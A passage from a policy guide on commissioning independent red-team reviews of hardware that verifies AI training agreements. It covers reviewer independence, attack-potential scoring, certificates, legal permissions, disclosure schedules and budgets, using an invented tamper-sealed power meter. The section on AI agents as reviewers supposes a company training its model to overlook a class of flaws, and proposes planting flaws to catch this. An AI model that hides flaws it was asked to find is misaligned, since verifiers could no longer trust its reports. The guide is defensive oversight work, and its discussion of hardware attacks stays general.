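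Brundage and colleagues agree that pay should not depend on the findings, but don't think this is enough. AI companies currently choose whether to let evaluators in, so an evaluator may soften its criticism to keep access to future models. They want alternatives in which the money comes from insurers, a pool run by a regulator, an industry levy or large customers. They don't recommend one of these, because there is little evidence about which works best, but they call for progress by the end of 2026.

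Brundage and colleagues propose rules that become stricter as more depends on the audit. At the third of four levels of assurance, the audited company is not allowed to pay for the audit. The fourth level is meant for purposes such as checking an agreement between the United States and China. It calls for several independently chosen teams with no shared dependencies, and for red teams to attack the verification mechanisms. They consider this level infeasible today but think it might be possible by late 2027 if significant investment starts soon.

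"No shared dependencies" is a demanding requirement, because two teams with different employers might still have the same funder or use the same software to look for flaws. An organiser should ask about these connections before treating two clean reports as independent evidence.

The proposal allows exceptions because experts are scarce, but the auditor must explain and disclose them. For example, someone who recently left an AI company could answer a narrow technical question as a subcontractor but could not lead the audit. That compromise would suit hardware reviews. A former chip designer could explain how a processor stores its keys, while someone with fewer ties to the manufacturer decided what to attack and signed the report.

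### Where to find reviewers

The people who could attack a verification system work in several professions, and each responds to different offers:

| Source | What they bring | What draws them | Stake to watch for |
|---|---|---|---|
| University hardware-security groups | Experience of new physical attacks | Publishable results, grants, access to equipment | A dramatic attack helps a career |
| Security audit firms | Broad reviews to a deadline | Fees and interesting work | Repeat business from technology companies |
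| Chip evaluation laboratories | Established methods for attacking payment cards and other secure chips | Steady contracts | Chip makers are their usual customers |
| AI evaluation organisations | Knowledge of AI models and workloads | Their mission, and access to AI systems | Shared funders and dependence on AI companies |
| National laboratories | Secure facilities and experience of arms control | Government orders and funding | National interest |
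| Hacker conferences | Unusual skills, and people on nobody's shortlist | A good puzzle, free hardware, recognition | Hard to know in advance |

No single type of reviewer covers everything. Academics may spend months on one memory attack but have no interest in checking whether Meta's phones accept an old attestation. An audit firm would routinely look for that mistake, but may lack equipment such as a laser. AI evaluation organisations mostly test what models do, so they are better suited to finding ways to disguise training than to opening seals. They are also small. Brundage and colleagues put METR at 21 to 50 people and Apollo Research at 15 to 20. The UK AI Security Institute is larger, with more than 100 technical staff.

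Chip evaluation laboratories may be the most neglected source of reviewers. They test how well products resist physical attack under certification schemes such as Common Criteria, an international standard for evaluating security products. The manufacturer usually pays, but a government body licenses the laboratory and oversees its work. These laboratories would need time to adapt, because an AI server uses far more power than a payment card and is much harder to enclose.

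The order in which an organisation approaches reviewers also matters. Baker and colleagues suggest building pilots first, then arranging world-class red-teaming, and only then starting mass production. Intelligence agencies and leading laboratories have little time to spare, and they shouldn't have to use it to find errors in the specification that a graduate student could have caught.

### Meeting specialists at their own conference

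A governance organisation can also go where security specialists already meet. On 17 May 2026, FAR.AI and the Center for AI Safety held a one-day workshop in San Francisco called AViD (Assurance and Verification of AI Development). They timed it to coincide with the IEEE Symposium on Security and Privacy, one of the main academic conferences on computer security, so specialists already in town could attend without a separate trip. *AViD Workshop 2026* (2026), FAR.AI's account of the event, reports that more than 100 researchers and engineers took part.

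Seven of the 11 speakers listed in *Workshop on Assurance and Verification of AI Development (AViD)* (2026) came from universities. One was Shahin Tajik of Worcester Polytechnic Institute, who presented ways to detect tampering from the physical properties of AI hardware. The workshop's topics included how to test verification systems against evasion and spoofing, and what red-teaming frameworks the field needs. Participants met under the Chatham House Rule, which lets people use what they hear but not reveal who said it. That should make it easier for company engineers to discuss weaknesses in their employers' products.

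The organisers offered research grants with a quick decision and a deadline about three weeks after the event. They also advertised a week-long hackathon in Cambridge, England, an incubator run by Coefficient Giving, and a call for proposals from the Institute for Progress, a Washington think tank, paying $10,000 for each winning idea. Amodo, Lucid Computing and RAND were hiring people to develop prototypes.

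Some of the grants could pay for attacks, but most of the other offers were for people who wanted to build something. A hardware specialist who joins Lucid can no longer give an outside opinion on Lucid's work. In such a small field, recruiting builders can leave few independent reviewers. The organisers of a future workshop could reserve some money for attacks and lend the winners equipment to take home.

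The attendance figure is encouraging, but it doesn't show how many new reviewers the workshop attracted. Some participants already knew the field well, such as Gabriel Kulp of RAND, who had been designing verification mechanisms for years. A better measure would be the number of security researchers new to AI verification who went on to examine a particular design.

### Reviewers for rival states

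In an agreement between rival states, a reviewer's nationality may matter more than who pays them. Baker and colleagues warn that chip designers, manufacturers, cloud companies and users could all work together against the verifier if their government coordinated them. An audit firm with no financial connection to the chip maker would offer little reassurance if the same government could give orders to both.

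*Flexible Hardware-Enabled Guarantees for AI Compute* (2025), from the same series as Petrie and Aarne's flexHEG study, describes the ideal inspector as a trusted third party that would see everything and report only whether each state was complying. Because such an inspector is hard to find, the study proposes giving that role to a mechanism on the chip. This could protect secrets during everyday checks, but the states would still have to agree on who designs, makes and reviews the mechanism.

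Reviewers from a neutral country could help, though few countries with the necessary expertise are neutral about AI chips. The Netherlands has excellent security researchers, but it is also home to ASML, whose chip-making machines are subject to export controls. AI evaluators are concentrated in two allied countries. According to Brundage and colleagues, all eight founding members of the AI Evaluator Forum, which sets shared standards for AI evaluation, are in the United States or Britain. Chinese restrictions on sending data abroad and American export controls could also stop foreign reviewers from seeing what they need.

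Each state will therefore probably insist on using its own reviewers. Those reviewers would have reason to search hard, because a flaw they missed might let the other side cheat. But they might also have a reason to keep quiet about a flaw they found, since it could let their own side cheat. Governments already face this choice with flaws in ordinary software. The United States has a formal process for deciding whether to tell the manufacturer about a flaw or keep it secret for intelligence and other government uses.

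A state has less to gain from keeping a flaw secret if it expects others to find it soon. The parties could encourage that expectation by letting academics from several countries attack the same equipment and publish the results. Both states would still run their own secret reviews, but neither could count on being the only one to know about a weakness.

States can also reduce how much they have to take on trust. If a component comes with a machine-checked proof that its code meets a specification, each state can check the proof with its own software, so it doesn't matter who wrote the proof. Adam Chlipala of MIT told the AViD workshop that cheaper methods of this kind could remove many software and hardware flaws. Each state would still have to check that the specification was right and that the finished device matched the design.

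To help check the device, each side could choose samples at random after manufacture, take them apart in its own laboratory and install others from the same batch. Brundage and colleagues include such destructive testing at their highest level of assurance. If the manufacturer had altered 5% of a large batch, a sample of 60 would have about a 95% chance of including at least one altered device. The laboratory would then have to recognise the alteration, which could be very difficult in a modern chip.

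### AI agents as reviewers

AI agents could relieve the shortage of specialists. According to *AViD Workshop 2026*, Anthropic reported in early 2026 that its Mythos model had found thousands of serious security flaws, including some in every major operating system and web browser. Anthropic sells AI models, so it had a reason to publicise their abilities. But software makers can test each reported flaw themselves, and Anthropic was worried enough about misuse to withhold Mythos from the public at the time.

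Verification systems contain a lot of software that AI agents could examine, including firmware, attestation services and the programs that compare records. An agent could probably read the code that Intel added to TDX much faster than Microsoft's team did. It could also repeat the review after every update, which human teams can rarely do.

An agent might suggest a way to attack a memory connection, but a person would still have to do the physical work of fitting the interposer. The agent's reports also take time to check. If it produced 500 suspected flaws and each took an engineer four hours to examine, checking them all would take 2,000 hours, or about a year of one engineer's time. A small organisation should ask for a working demonstration with each report wherever possible, so that its engineers spend less time on false alarms.

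The main objection is that the companies that make the best agents would also be subject to verification. If an agreement limited AI training, Anthropic could be a prover, and its model would review the system meant to check Anthropic. The company could in theory train the model to overlook a particular kind of flaw. A simpler danger is that if the model ran on Anthropic's servers, the company could see every weakness the model found. Anthropic might never misuse that information, but a rival state would be unlikely to rely on its word.

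An organisation can avoid the second danger by running an open-weight model, which anyone can download, on its own machines. To reduce the first, it could use models from competing companies, preferably in different countries. This is the same idea as hiring opposed human reviewers, but the models may have been trained on much of the same text and could miss the same flaws. If they all find nothing, that is weaker evidence than the same number of clean reports from independent teams.

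An organiser can test how well an agent searches by planting flaws. Suppose the organiser hides ten flaws in a copy of the software, and the agent finds seven of them along with 14 real ones. If the real flaws are about as hard to find as the planted ones, there are about 20 real flaws in all, and about six have not been found. The planted flaws should cover every class that matters, because an agent trained to miss one class could still do well on the others.

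Agents might be especially useful to rival states if they could examine secret designs without passing them on. The AViD account lists confidential analysis by AI models as a subject for further research. An agent could read a chip's design on an isolated machine, report only the flaws, and have its memory wiped afterwards. But both states would first have to trust the isolated machine, which might depend on the same TEEs and sealed enclosures they wanted to review.

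Provers can use AI agents too, so a verifier should assume that a prover already knows about any flaw a widely available agent can find. Designers should therefore run several agents on their software and fix the flaws the agents find before asking a human specialist to spend months on it.

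## Drawing up the commission

Once an organisation has found suitable reviewers, it has to agree with them on what they will attack and who will see the results. Suppose a small governance organisation has designed a sealed power meter for racks of AI chips. The meter signs each reading with a secret key, and a verifier can check the readings for signs of AI training. The organisation has a design document and eight prototypes, each with stickers over its screws that should tear if anyone opens the meter. The meter and its figures are invented.

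### The claim and the attacker

As in a design review, the organisation should start with a claim that a reviewer could prove false. "The meter is tamper-evident" is too vague. A better claim is that nobody left alone with the meter for 30 days can make it sign a reading more than 5% too low without leaving a mark that a trained inspector would find within ten minutes. Each number prevents a later argument. Without the ten-minute limit, for example, the organisation could dismiss a successful attack by saying that someone with a microscope would have noticed the mark.

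Evaluation laboratories work similarly under the Common Criteria. The developer writes a "security target" setting out the product's security requirements, and the laboratory evaluates the product against it, as atsec's *Developer intro to CC* (2024) explains. A small organisation can skip the formal language and attach a two-page version to its contract.

The second page should describe the attacker. For the meter, this is a prover who controls the room, has a year to prepare and $100,000 to spend, and wants to avoid being caught. The organisation should state explicitly that the attacker includes the machine's administrators. The Common Criteria note that evaluations typically assume administrators always follow the rules, which would exclude the prover's own staff from the list of attackers.

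A small organisation cannot pay reviewers to work for a year, but it can make up for some of the missing time by giving them information that a real attacker would have to discover. The reviewers can then estimate how much longer the attack would take without that information.

### Scope and exclusions

The contract should list everything that the reviewers may attack. For the meter, that means the enclosure, the circuit board, the chip that stores the key, the firmware, the verifier's program for checking signatures, and the inspectors' routine. Each exclusion needs a reason and the name of somebody who will cover it instead:

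| Excluded | Reason | Who should cover it |
|---|---|---|
| Cables that carry power around the meter | They depend on the building | Inspectors, at installation |
| The factory that makes the key-storage chip | The organisation can't get in | Nobody yet, so the report must say so |
| The software that recognises training | A different team is testing it | That team, with results by an agreed date |

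The Common Criteria have a useful rule for what to exclude from testing. Developers may make assumptions only about a product's surroundings, not about how the product itself behaves, because evaluators accept assumptions without testing them. A developer may therefore assume that inspectors visit every 30 days, but the claim that nobody can lift the stickers intact has to be tested. A verifier has to be stricter about assumptions, because the prover controls most of the surroundings.

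Reviewers sometimes notice a weakness just outside the agreed scope. A governance organisation should let them spend perhaps a tenth of their time on anything that looks suspicious, after asking the owner's permission if it belongs to someone else. By contrast, one type of Common Criteria evaluation, called exact conformance, prohibits the laboratory from going beyond the scope of the claims.

### Choosing the review and supplying the hardware

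The organisation has a document and eight prototype boxes, so it should start with a design review on paper and then commission an attack on the boxes. Eight are too few for an open challenge, and a trial in a working data centre would be premature because the stickers might come off easily.

An organisation with a fixed budget could borrow from EN 17640, a European standard for evaluations that take a set amount of time. According to iTeh Standards' *Fixed-time cybersecurity evaluation methodology for ICT products* (2022), the standard defines skill levels and estimates the work for each task, which makes the cost easier to predict. But reviewers stop when the time runs out, even if they are close to a working attack, so the contract should require them to list any ideas they didn't finish exploring. When comparing evaluation laboratories, known as ITSEFs, the organisation can also ask whether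 they meet the requirements in *Minimum ITSEF requirements for security evaluations of Hardware devices with security boxes* (2023) from ENISA, the European Union's cybersecurity agency.

The reviewers should receive the full design, source code, circuit diagrams, earlier test results and a list of weaknesses the designers already suspect. Some organisations withhold documents to make a test more realistic, but they then pay experts to work out facts that the designers could have explained in an afternoon.

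Reviewers will probably destroy some of the hardware. ENISA's rating method, described below, distinguishes three kinds of sample, and the organisation could supply all three: two empty boxes for practising on the enclosure, four working boxes with test keys, and two fully operational boxes whose keys the reviewers don't know. The organisation could also tell reviewers the key in one of the test boxes, so that they can quickly see whether a measurement reveals anything about it. ENISA's smartcard guide has rules for such "open samples", including how to allow for the extra help when rating an attack.

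### How laboratories rate an attack

Laboratories that use the Common Criteria measure an attack's difficulty in points, called its attack potential. ENISA's *Application of Attack Potential to Hardware Devices with Security Boxes* (2025) gives a scale for devices like the meter. (The European Commission had not yet formally adopted this version when ENISA published it.) The laboratory gives points for six factors:

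- **Time:** how many hours of work the attack takes.
- **Expertise:** whether it needs an amateur, an expert, or experts in several fields.
- **Knowledge of the target:** whether public information is enough or the attacker needs confidential design documents.
- **Samples:** how many devices the attacker needs and whether they have to work.
- **Equipment:** from ordinary tools to machines built for the purpose.
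- **Window of opportunity:** how long the attacker needs access while at risk of being noticed.

It scores each factor twice, once for finding the attack and once for repeating it on another device with written instructions, then adds up all the points. A complete attack has to reach something valuable, such as the signing key, so removing the lid does not count on its own.

Repeating an attack can take skill even after the research behind it has been published. EUCLEAK, published by the security firm NinjaLab in 2024, recovers the signing key from a chip used in YubiKeys, small devices for logging in securely. In *Adventures in EM Side-channel Attacks*, Kondziela (2025) writes that someone asked NCC Group to duplicate the attack, and calls the work "particularly crafty".

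Suppose the reviewers find a way to open the meter, read its key and close it again without leaving a visible mark. An expert spent three weeks developing the attack, using two working meters, specialised equipment and a document that the organisation gives out only on request. A less experienced person could repeat it in six hours. The organisation is also considering a more expensive design, in which a fine wire mesh surrounds the electronics and the meter erases its key if anyone cuts the mesh. Experts in several fields needed three months and four working meters to develop the best attack on that version, and an expert would need four days to repeat it.

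| Factor | Stickers: find | Stickers: repeat | Mesh: find | Mesh: repeat |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Time | 3 | 2 | 5 | 3 |
| Expertise | 2 | 1 | 5 | 3 |
| Knowledge | 2 | 0 | 2 | 0 |
| Samples | 3 | 4 | 4 | 4 |
| Equipment | 3 | 4 | 3 | 4 |
| Window of opportunity | 0 | 0 | 0 | 0 |
| **Subtotal** | **13** | **11** | **19** | **14** |

The totals are 24 for the stickers and 33 for the mesh. On ENISA's scale, scores below 14 get no rating, 14 to 15.5 is "basic", 16 to 24.5 is "enhanced-basic", 25 to 34.5 is "moderate", and 35 or more is "high". A policy reader who knows nothing about electronics can see that the mesh raises the meter's rating by one band, and ask whether that is worth the extra cost.

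The score for the last factor depends on the threat model. The prover owns the building and can work without fear of interruption, so it scores zero. An intruder in someone else's data centre would risk being noticed for six hours, which adds three points and brings the same attack on the same stickers to 27, or "moderate". A manufacturer could honestly quote the higher band to cloud customers, but a verifier should use the lower one.

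The scale also slightly overrates the meter by giving four points for obtaining an operational device, even though the verifier would deliver one to the prover. If the organisation published its design, the attacker wouldn't need the restricted document either, which accounts for another two points. Without those six points, the totals would be 18 and 27, still in the same bands.

### Where the score can mislead

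The organisation should ask for a separate subtotal for each phase, along with the hours and the price of the equipment, because attacks with the same total can take very different amounts of time to repeat. One attack might score 20 to find and 4 to repeat, while another scores 10 and 14. Both total 24, but repeating the first could take less than an hour per box and repeating the second up to a week. For 1,250 boxes, that is less than 1,250 hours of work compared with as much as 50,000. The two subtotals correspond roughly to *F* and *k*, the development cost and the cost per chip in the formula from the design review.

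GlobalPlatform, an industry body that sets standards for secure chips, notes in *Attack Experts WG for CSVF* (2026) that ratings do not really consider attacks made up of several parts. A prover that has to fool a power meter and a network tap at the same time is attempting such an attack, and separate scores for the two devices won't show how hard it is to fool both.

Readers should also check which scale a laboratory used, because a 24 on the generic Common Criteria scale is not comparable with a 24 on ENISA's scale for boxes. According to GlobalPlatform, the generic scale gives up to 19 points for time alone, while ENISA's gives at most 12 across both phases.

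Scores also fall as equipment becomes cheaper, as it did for attacks on server memory. If a similar price drop moved an attack's equipment from ENISA's "bespoke" category to "specialised", its score would drop by four points even if the design stayed the same. A rating should therefore carry a date, and somebody should check it again every year or two.

A design's score depends on the easiest attack anyone has found, so the mesh might score higher simply because the reviewers spent less time on it. When the organisation compares designs, it should pay for equal effort on each and publish the hours spent. It also needs to decide who settles disagreements over the points. In a European certification, the developer can challenge the laboratory's figures and a certification body decides, but a private contract has no such body unless the parties name one.

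### What a certificate covers

The key-storage chip in the meter may come with a certificate, which could save the organisation some work. The two most common kinds are FIPS 140-3 and Common Criteria certificates.

FIPS 140-3 is a US standard for cryptographic modules, the parts of a product that hold keys and perform encryption. It has four levels and covers areas including physical security, self-tests and the management of secret keys. The manufacturer has an accredited laboratory test the module against these requirements, and the US and Canadian governments, which run the certification programme together, then review the laboratory's report. NIST's *FIPS 140-3 Management Manual* (2025) describes this as conformance testing, which is narrower than red-teaming.

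NIST warns that validating a module gives no assurance that a product uses it correctly. For instance, the meter's chip might protect its key perfectly and still sign any number the rest of the circuit board sends it. An attacker could then have it sign false readings without learning the key.

NIST's *Validated Modules* explains that the standard also has no requirements about a module's supply chain or the reliability and ownership of its suppliers, and leaves those questions to the buyer. For rival states, these may be the most important questions. The certificate applies to particular versions and may come with conditions, which NIST's *Caveats* describes. For example, a module might be secure only if the user fits its tamper seals as specified. Keyfactor's *FIPS 140-3* gives 21 September 2026 as the date the last certificates under the older FIPS 140-2 standard moved to a "historical"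 list, and NIST advises US agencies not to put modules from that list into new systems.

A Common Criteria certificate can cover a whole product, but its meaning depends on the security target, so two certified products may have met very different requirements. The Common Criteria do not cover the strength of encryption algorithms, though a national certification scheme may assess it separately. If a component can't be examined because its maker won't supply the evidence, the developer can treat it as part of the product's environment and state that it must work as intended. A reader should look for such a component in the security target, because it may be the one the prover would attack.

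Even thorough evaluations miss flaws. NinjaLab reported that the EUCLEAK flaw had gone unnoticed through about 80 Common Criteria evaluations over 14 years. Germany's federal cybersecurity office had certified some of the affected products. heise online's *EUCLEAK* reports that these products needed new certificates because only updated software met the criteria.

A certificate is still useful because another laboratory has already checked many of the basics. The organisation can ask its own reviewers to skip those and concentrate on how the meter uses the chip. It should give the reviewers the full security target or FIPS security policy.

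### Permission to attack

Reviewers need written permission from everyone whose equipment they might access. In the United States, the Computer Fraud and Abuse Act makes it an offence to access a computer without authorisation. The organisation commissioning the review can authorise attacks on its own devices and test server, but not on its cloud provider's machines or the chip maker's update service. The contract should name the devices, accounts and network addresses that reviewers may attack, the dates when they may do so, and someone they can call if a test goes wrong.

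The organisation should also offer a safe harbour, which is a promise not to sue or report researchers who act in good faith and follow the rules. The promise binds only the organisation. In 2022 the US Department of Justice told federal prosecutors not to charge good-faith security research under the Computer Fraud and Abuse Act, but the department can change that policy, and it does not prevent private lawsuits. The organisation therefore has good reason to ask the makers of important components for permission too.

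Copyright law can apply as well, because firmware is a copyrighted work and manufacturers often lock it. US law generally forbids anyone to "circumvent a technological measure" that controls access to such a work, according to the U.S. Copyright Office's *Exemption to Prohibition on Circumvention of Copyright Protection Systems for Access Control* (2024). The music industry's lawyers used the same law against Felten's team. Reviewers can now rely on two exemptions:

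- A permanent one for security testing, listed in the U.S. Copyright Office's 2021 rule as section 1201(j), requires authorisation from the owner or operator of the computer.
- A temporary one covers good-faith security research, including research on devices that the researcher has lawfully acquired. The Librarian of Congress decides every three years whether to renew it.

The temporary exemption has become broader over time. In *The Copyright Office expands your security research rights* (2021), GitHub welcomed a revision that also covered privacy research. In 2024 the Copyright Office recommended renewing every earlier exemption for which someone had filed a petition, and the new rule took effect on 28 October, according to Mondaq's *Final Rule Issued in the US Copyright Office's Ninth Triennial Section 1201*. The next round is due in October 2027, so anyone planning a project that might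 run past then should check whether the exemption still applies. The exemption covers only getting past a lock, and does not extend to giving other people a tool for doing so or to liability under other laws.

Research on AI models has less protection. In 2024 the Copyright Office refused an exemption for studying the trustworthiness of AI systems, as IPWatchdog's *Copyright Office Denies Proposed AI Security Research Exemption in Triennial Rulemaking* (2024) reports. The head of the office thought the researchers' difficulties came from companies' control of their platforms rather than from this part of copyright law. Law360's *AI Researchers Lose Bid For DMCA Anti-Hacking Carveout* reports that a US telecommunications agency had supported the request. The refusal doesn't affect an attack on a power meter, but a reviewer who wants to test whether a company is serving the model it declared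 should get the company's permission.

Export controls can restrict who may read the documents. Under US rules, showing controlled technical information to a foreign national can count as an export to that person's country, even if it happens inside the United States. Whether this requires a licence depends on the technology and the person's nationality. A Chinese reviewer might therefore not be allowed to see a chip maker's confidential design for an advanced AI processor, and the organisation might need a licence to send the processor itself abroad.

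These rules generally don't cover information that anyone can freely obtain, so the organisation can make its own design easier to share by publishing it, but it can't publish a manufacturer's secrets. It should ask a lawyer to check the documents before sending them, and put any controlled details in a separate annex. In this example that should be fairly simple, because the meter uses ordinary chips and reviewers can attack it without knowing how an AI processor works.

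### Whether to publish the flaws

The case for secrecy is stronger than usual when devices are meant to constrain states, because a government could use a published attack before inspectors had replaced the devices. Published tools, like DDRop's board designs, make such an attack easier.

Hardware makes the problem worse because some flaws are impossible to patch. Manufacturers could fix some of the products affected by EUCLEAK with new software, but nobody can update a YubiKey's firmware, so owners of older keys had to replace them or accept the risk.

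However, states are also the attackers most likely to find a flaw by themselves. If three governments are looking for a flaw and each has a 10% chance of finding it in any three-month period, the chance that at least one has found it after a year is about 72%. By then, the verifier would mainly be hiding the flaw from the public and from other designers, who might repeat it. Secrecy also makes it easier for an organisation that has promoted a design to hide its flaws, and legislators could vote for an agreement without knowing that its main safeguard had failed.

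The argument for publishing the existence of a flaw is much stronger than the one for publishing how to exploit it. If a government knows that somebody with $5,000 of equipment can forge a meter's readings in six hours, it can decide whether to rely on the meter without knowing how the forgery is done.

That leaves several middle courses, which the organisation can combine. Besides coordinated disclosure, the reviewers can publish a summary report with the class of weakness, the access and cost involved, the rating and the remedy, but no working details. They can also delay the details until inspectors have repaired or replaced the devices. A schedule for installed meters might look like this:

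| When | Who receives it | What they receive |
|---|---|---|
| Immediately | The maker and all parties to the agreement | The full report |
| Within 30 days | The public | A summary, and a hash of the full report |
| After repairs, or after 12 months at the latest | The public | The method and test data, but no ready-made tools |

The final deadline prevents a maker from delaying publication indefinitely by not finishing the repairs. The hash lets readers confirm later that nobody rewrote the report in the meantime. Twelve months may be too short to replace thousands of devices, so the parties could allow one extension if an independent person agrees it is necessary.

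Giving all the parties the full report at once avoids suspicion of the verifier, but the report includes instructions for cheating. The verifier can reduce the risk by inspecting every installed meter just before it sends the report, and again soon afterwards.

If a flaw can't be patched, the verifier may still be able to make it useless to an attacker. ENISA gives the example of a key that takes two weeks to steal but changes every week, so the stolen key is out of date before the attacker can use it. Such a change would not help the sticker-sealed meter, which can be attacked in six hours, so the organisation would have to use the mesh or give up its claim about a prover who has 30 days alone with the meter.

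Prototypes don't need this schedule, so the organisation can publish everything about them after the retest. The exception is a flaw in a component that other products use. If the reviewers broke the key-storage chip, they might have found a way into millions of payment terminals, so the contract should specify who will tell the chip's maker and how long everyone will wait before publishing.

### Payment and the retest

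The organisation could pay a flat fee in three parts: 40% at the start, 40% when it receives the draft report and 20% after the retest. It should be allowed to correct factual errors in the draft and add a reply, but not to remove findings or soften the conclusions. If the reviewers find nothing, their report should still give the hours they spent, the samples they used and everything they left out.

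The organisation should pay in advance for a retest to check whether the repairs work, because by the end of a project the money has often gone and the designers are keen to move on. The reviewers should spend part of the retest trying to get around the repairs as well as repeating the original attack, since a new seal, for example, might stop one method of opening a box but make another easier.

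Devices already in use shouldn't have to wait for the retest to get a fix. NIST (2016) recommends that makers of certified modules deal with a known risk quickly and then have the updated version validated through a faster process. A verifier could follow the same order, as long as the prover agrees to the update and can check what it contains.

### What it might cost

In 2026 NIST charges between $16,000 and $19,000 to review a full FIPS 140-3 submission, depending on the security level, and $3,000 or $4,000 more if the review takes extra time. The testing laboratory charges a separate fee, according to NIST's *Information on CST Lab Accreditation and Fees* (2016). Certifying a prototype would waste money, since the design will probably change and the certificate would apply only to the old version.

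The two WhatsApp audits better show how much work a serious review takes. Neither report gives a price, but at an assumed $1,500 to $2,500 a day, Trail of Bits' 12 engineer-weeks would cost about $90,000 to $150,000 and NCC Group's 115 person-days about $170,000 to $290,000.

A review of the power meter could be much smaller. The following budget is illustrative, and all its prices are assumptions:

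| Item | Calculation | Cost |
|---|---|---|
| Design review on paper | 10 days at $1,500 | $15,000 |
| Laboratory attack on the boxes | 30 days at $2,000 | $60,000 |
| Second team repeats part of the work | 4 days at $2,000 | $8,000 |
| Two inspectors look for signs of tampering | 8 days in total at $1,000 | $8,000 |
| Ten boxes, two of them built after the repairs | $1,200 each | $12,000 |
| Legal advice | Fixed fee | $10,000 |
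| Retest | 5 days at $2,000 | $10,000 |
| Reserve for surprises | | $17,000 |
| **Total** | | **$140,000** |

The commission needs to include inspectors, who are easy to forget, because the claim depends on what a trained person would notice in ten minutes. Without them, the reviewers could show that they had opened a box and closed it again, but not whether an inspector would notice.

An organisation with $60,000 could keep the design review and pay for 15 days in the laboratory, five boxes, three days of retesting and $3,000 of legal advice. It would have to ask a narrower question, such as whether an expert can read the key from an opened box. The stickers and the inspectors would remain untested, so the organisation could not yet claim that the meter was tamper-evident. But if the expert read the key on the second day, the organisation could spend its next grant on the mesh.
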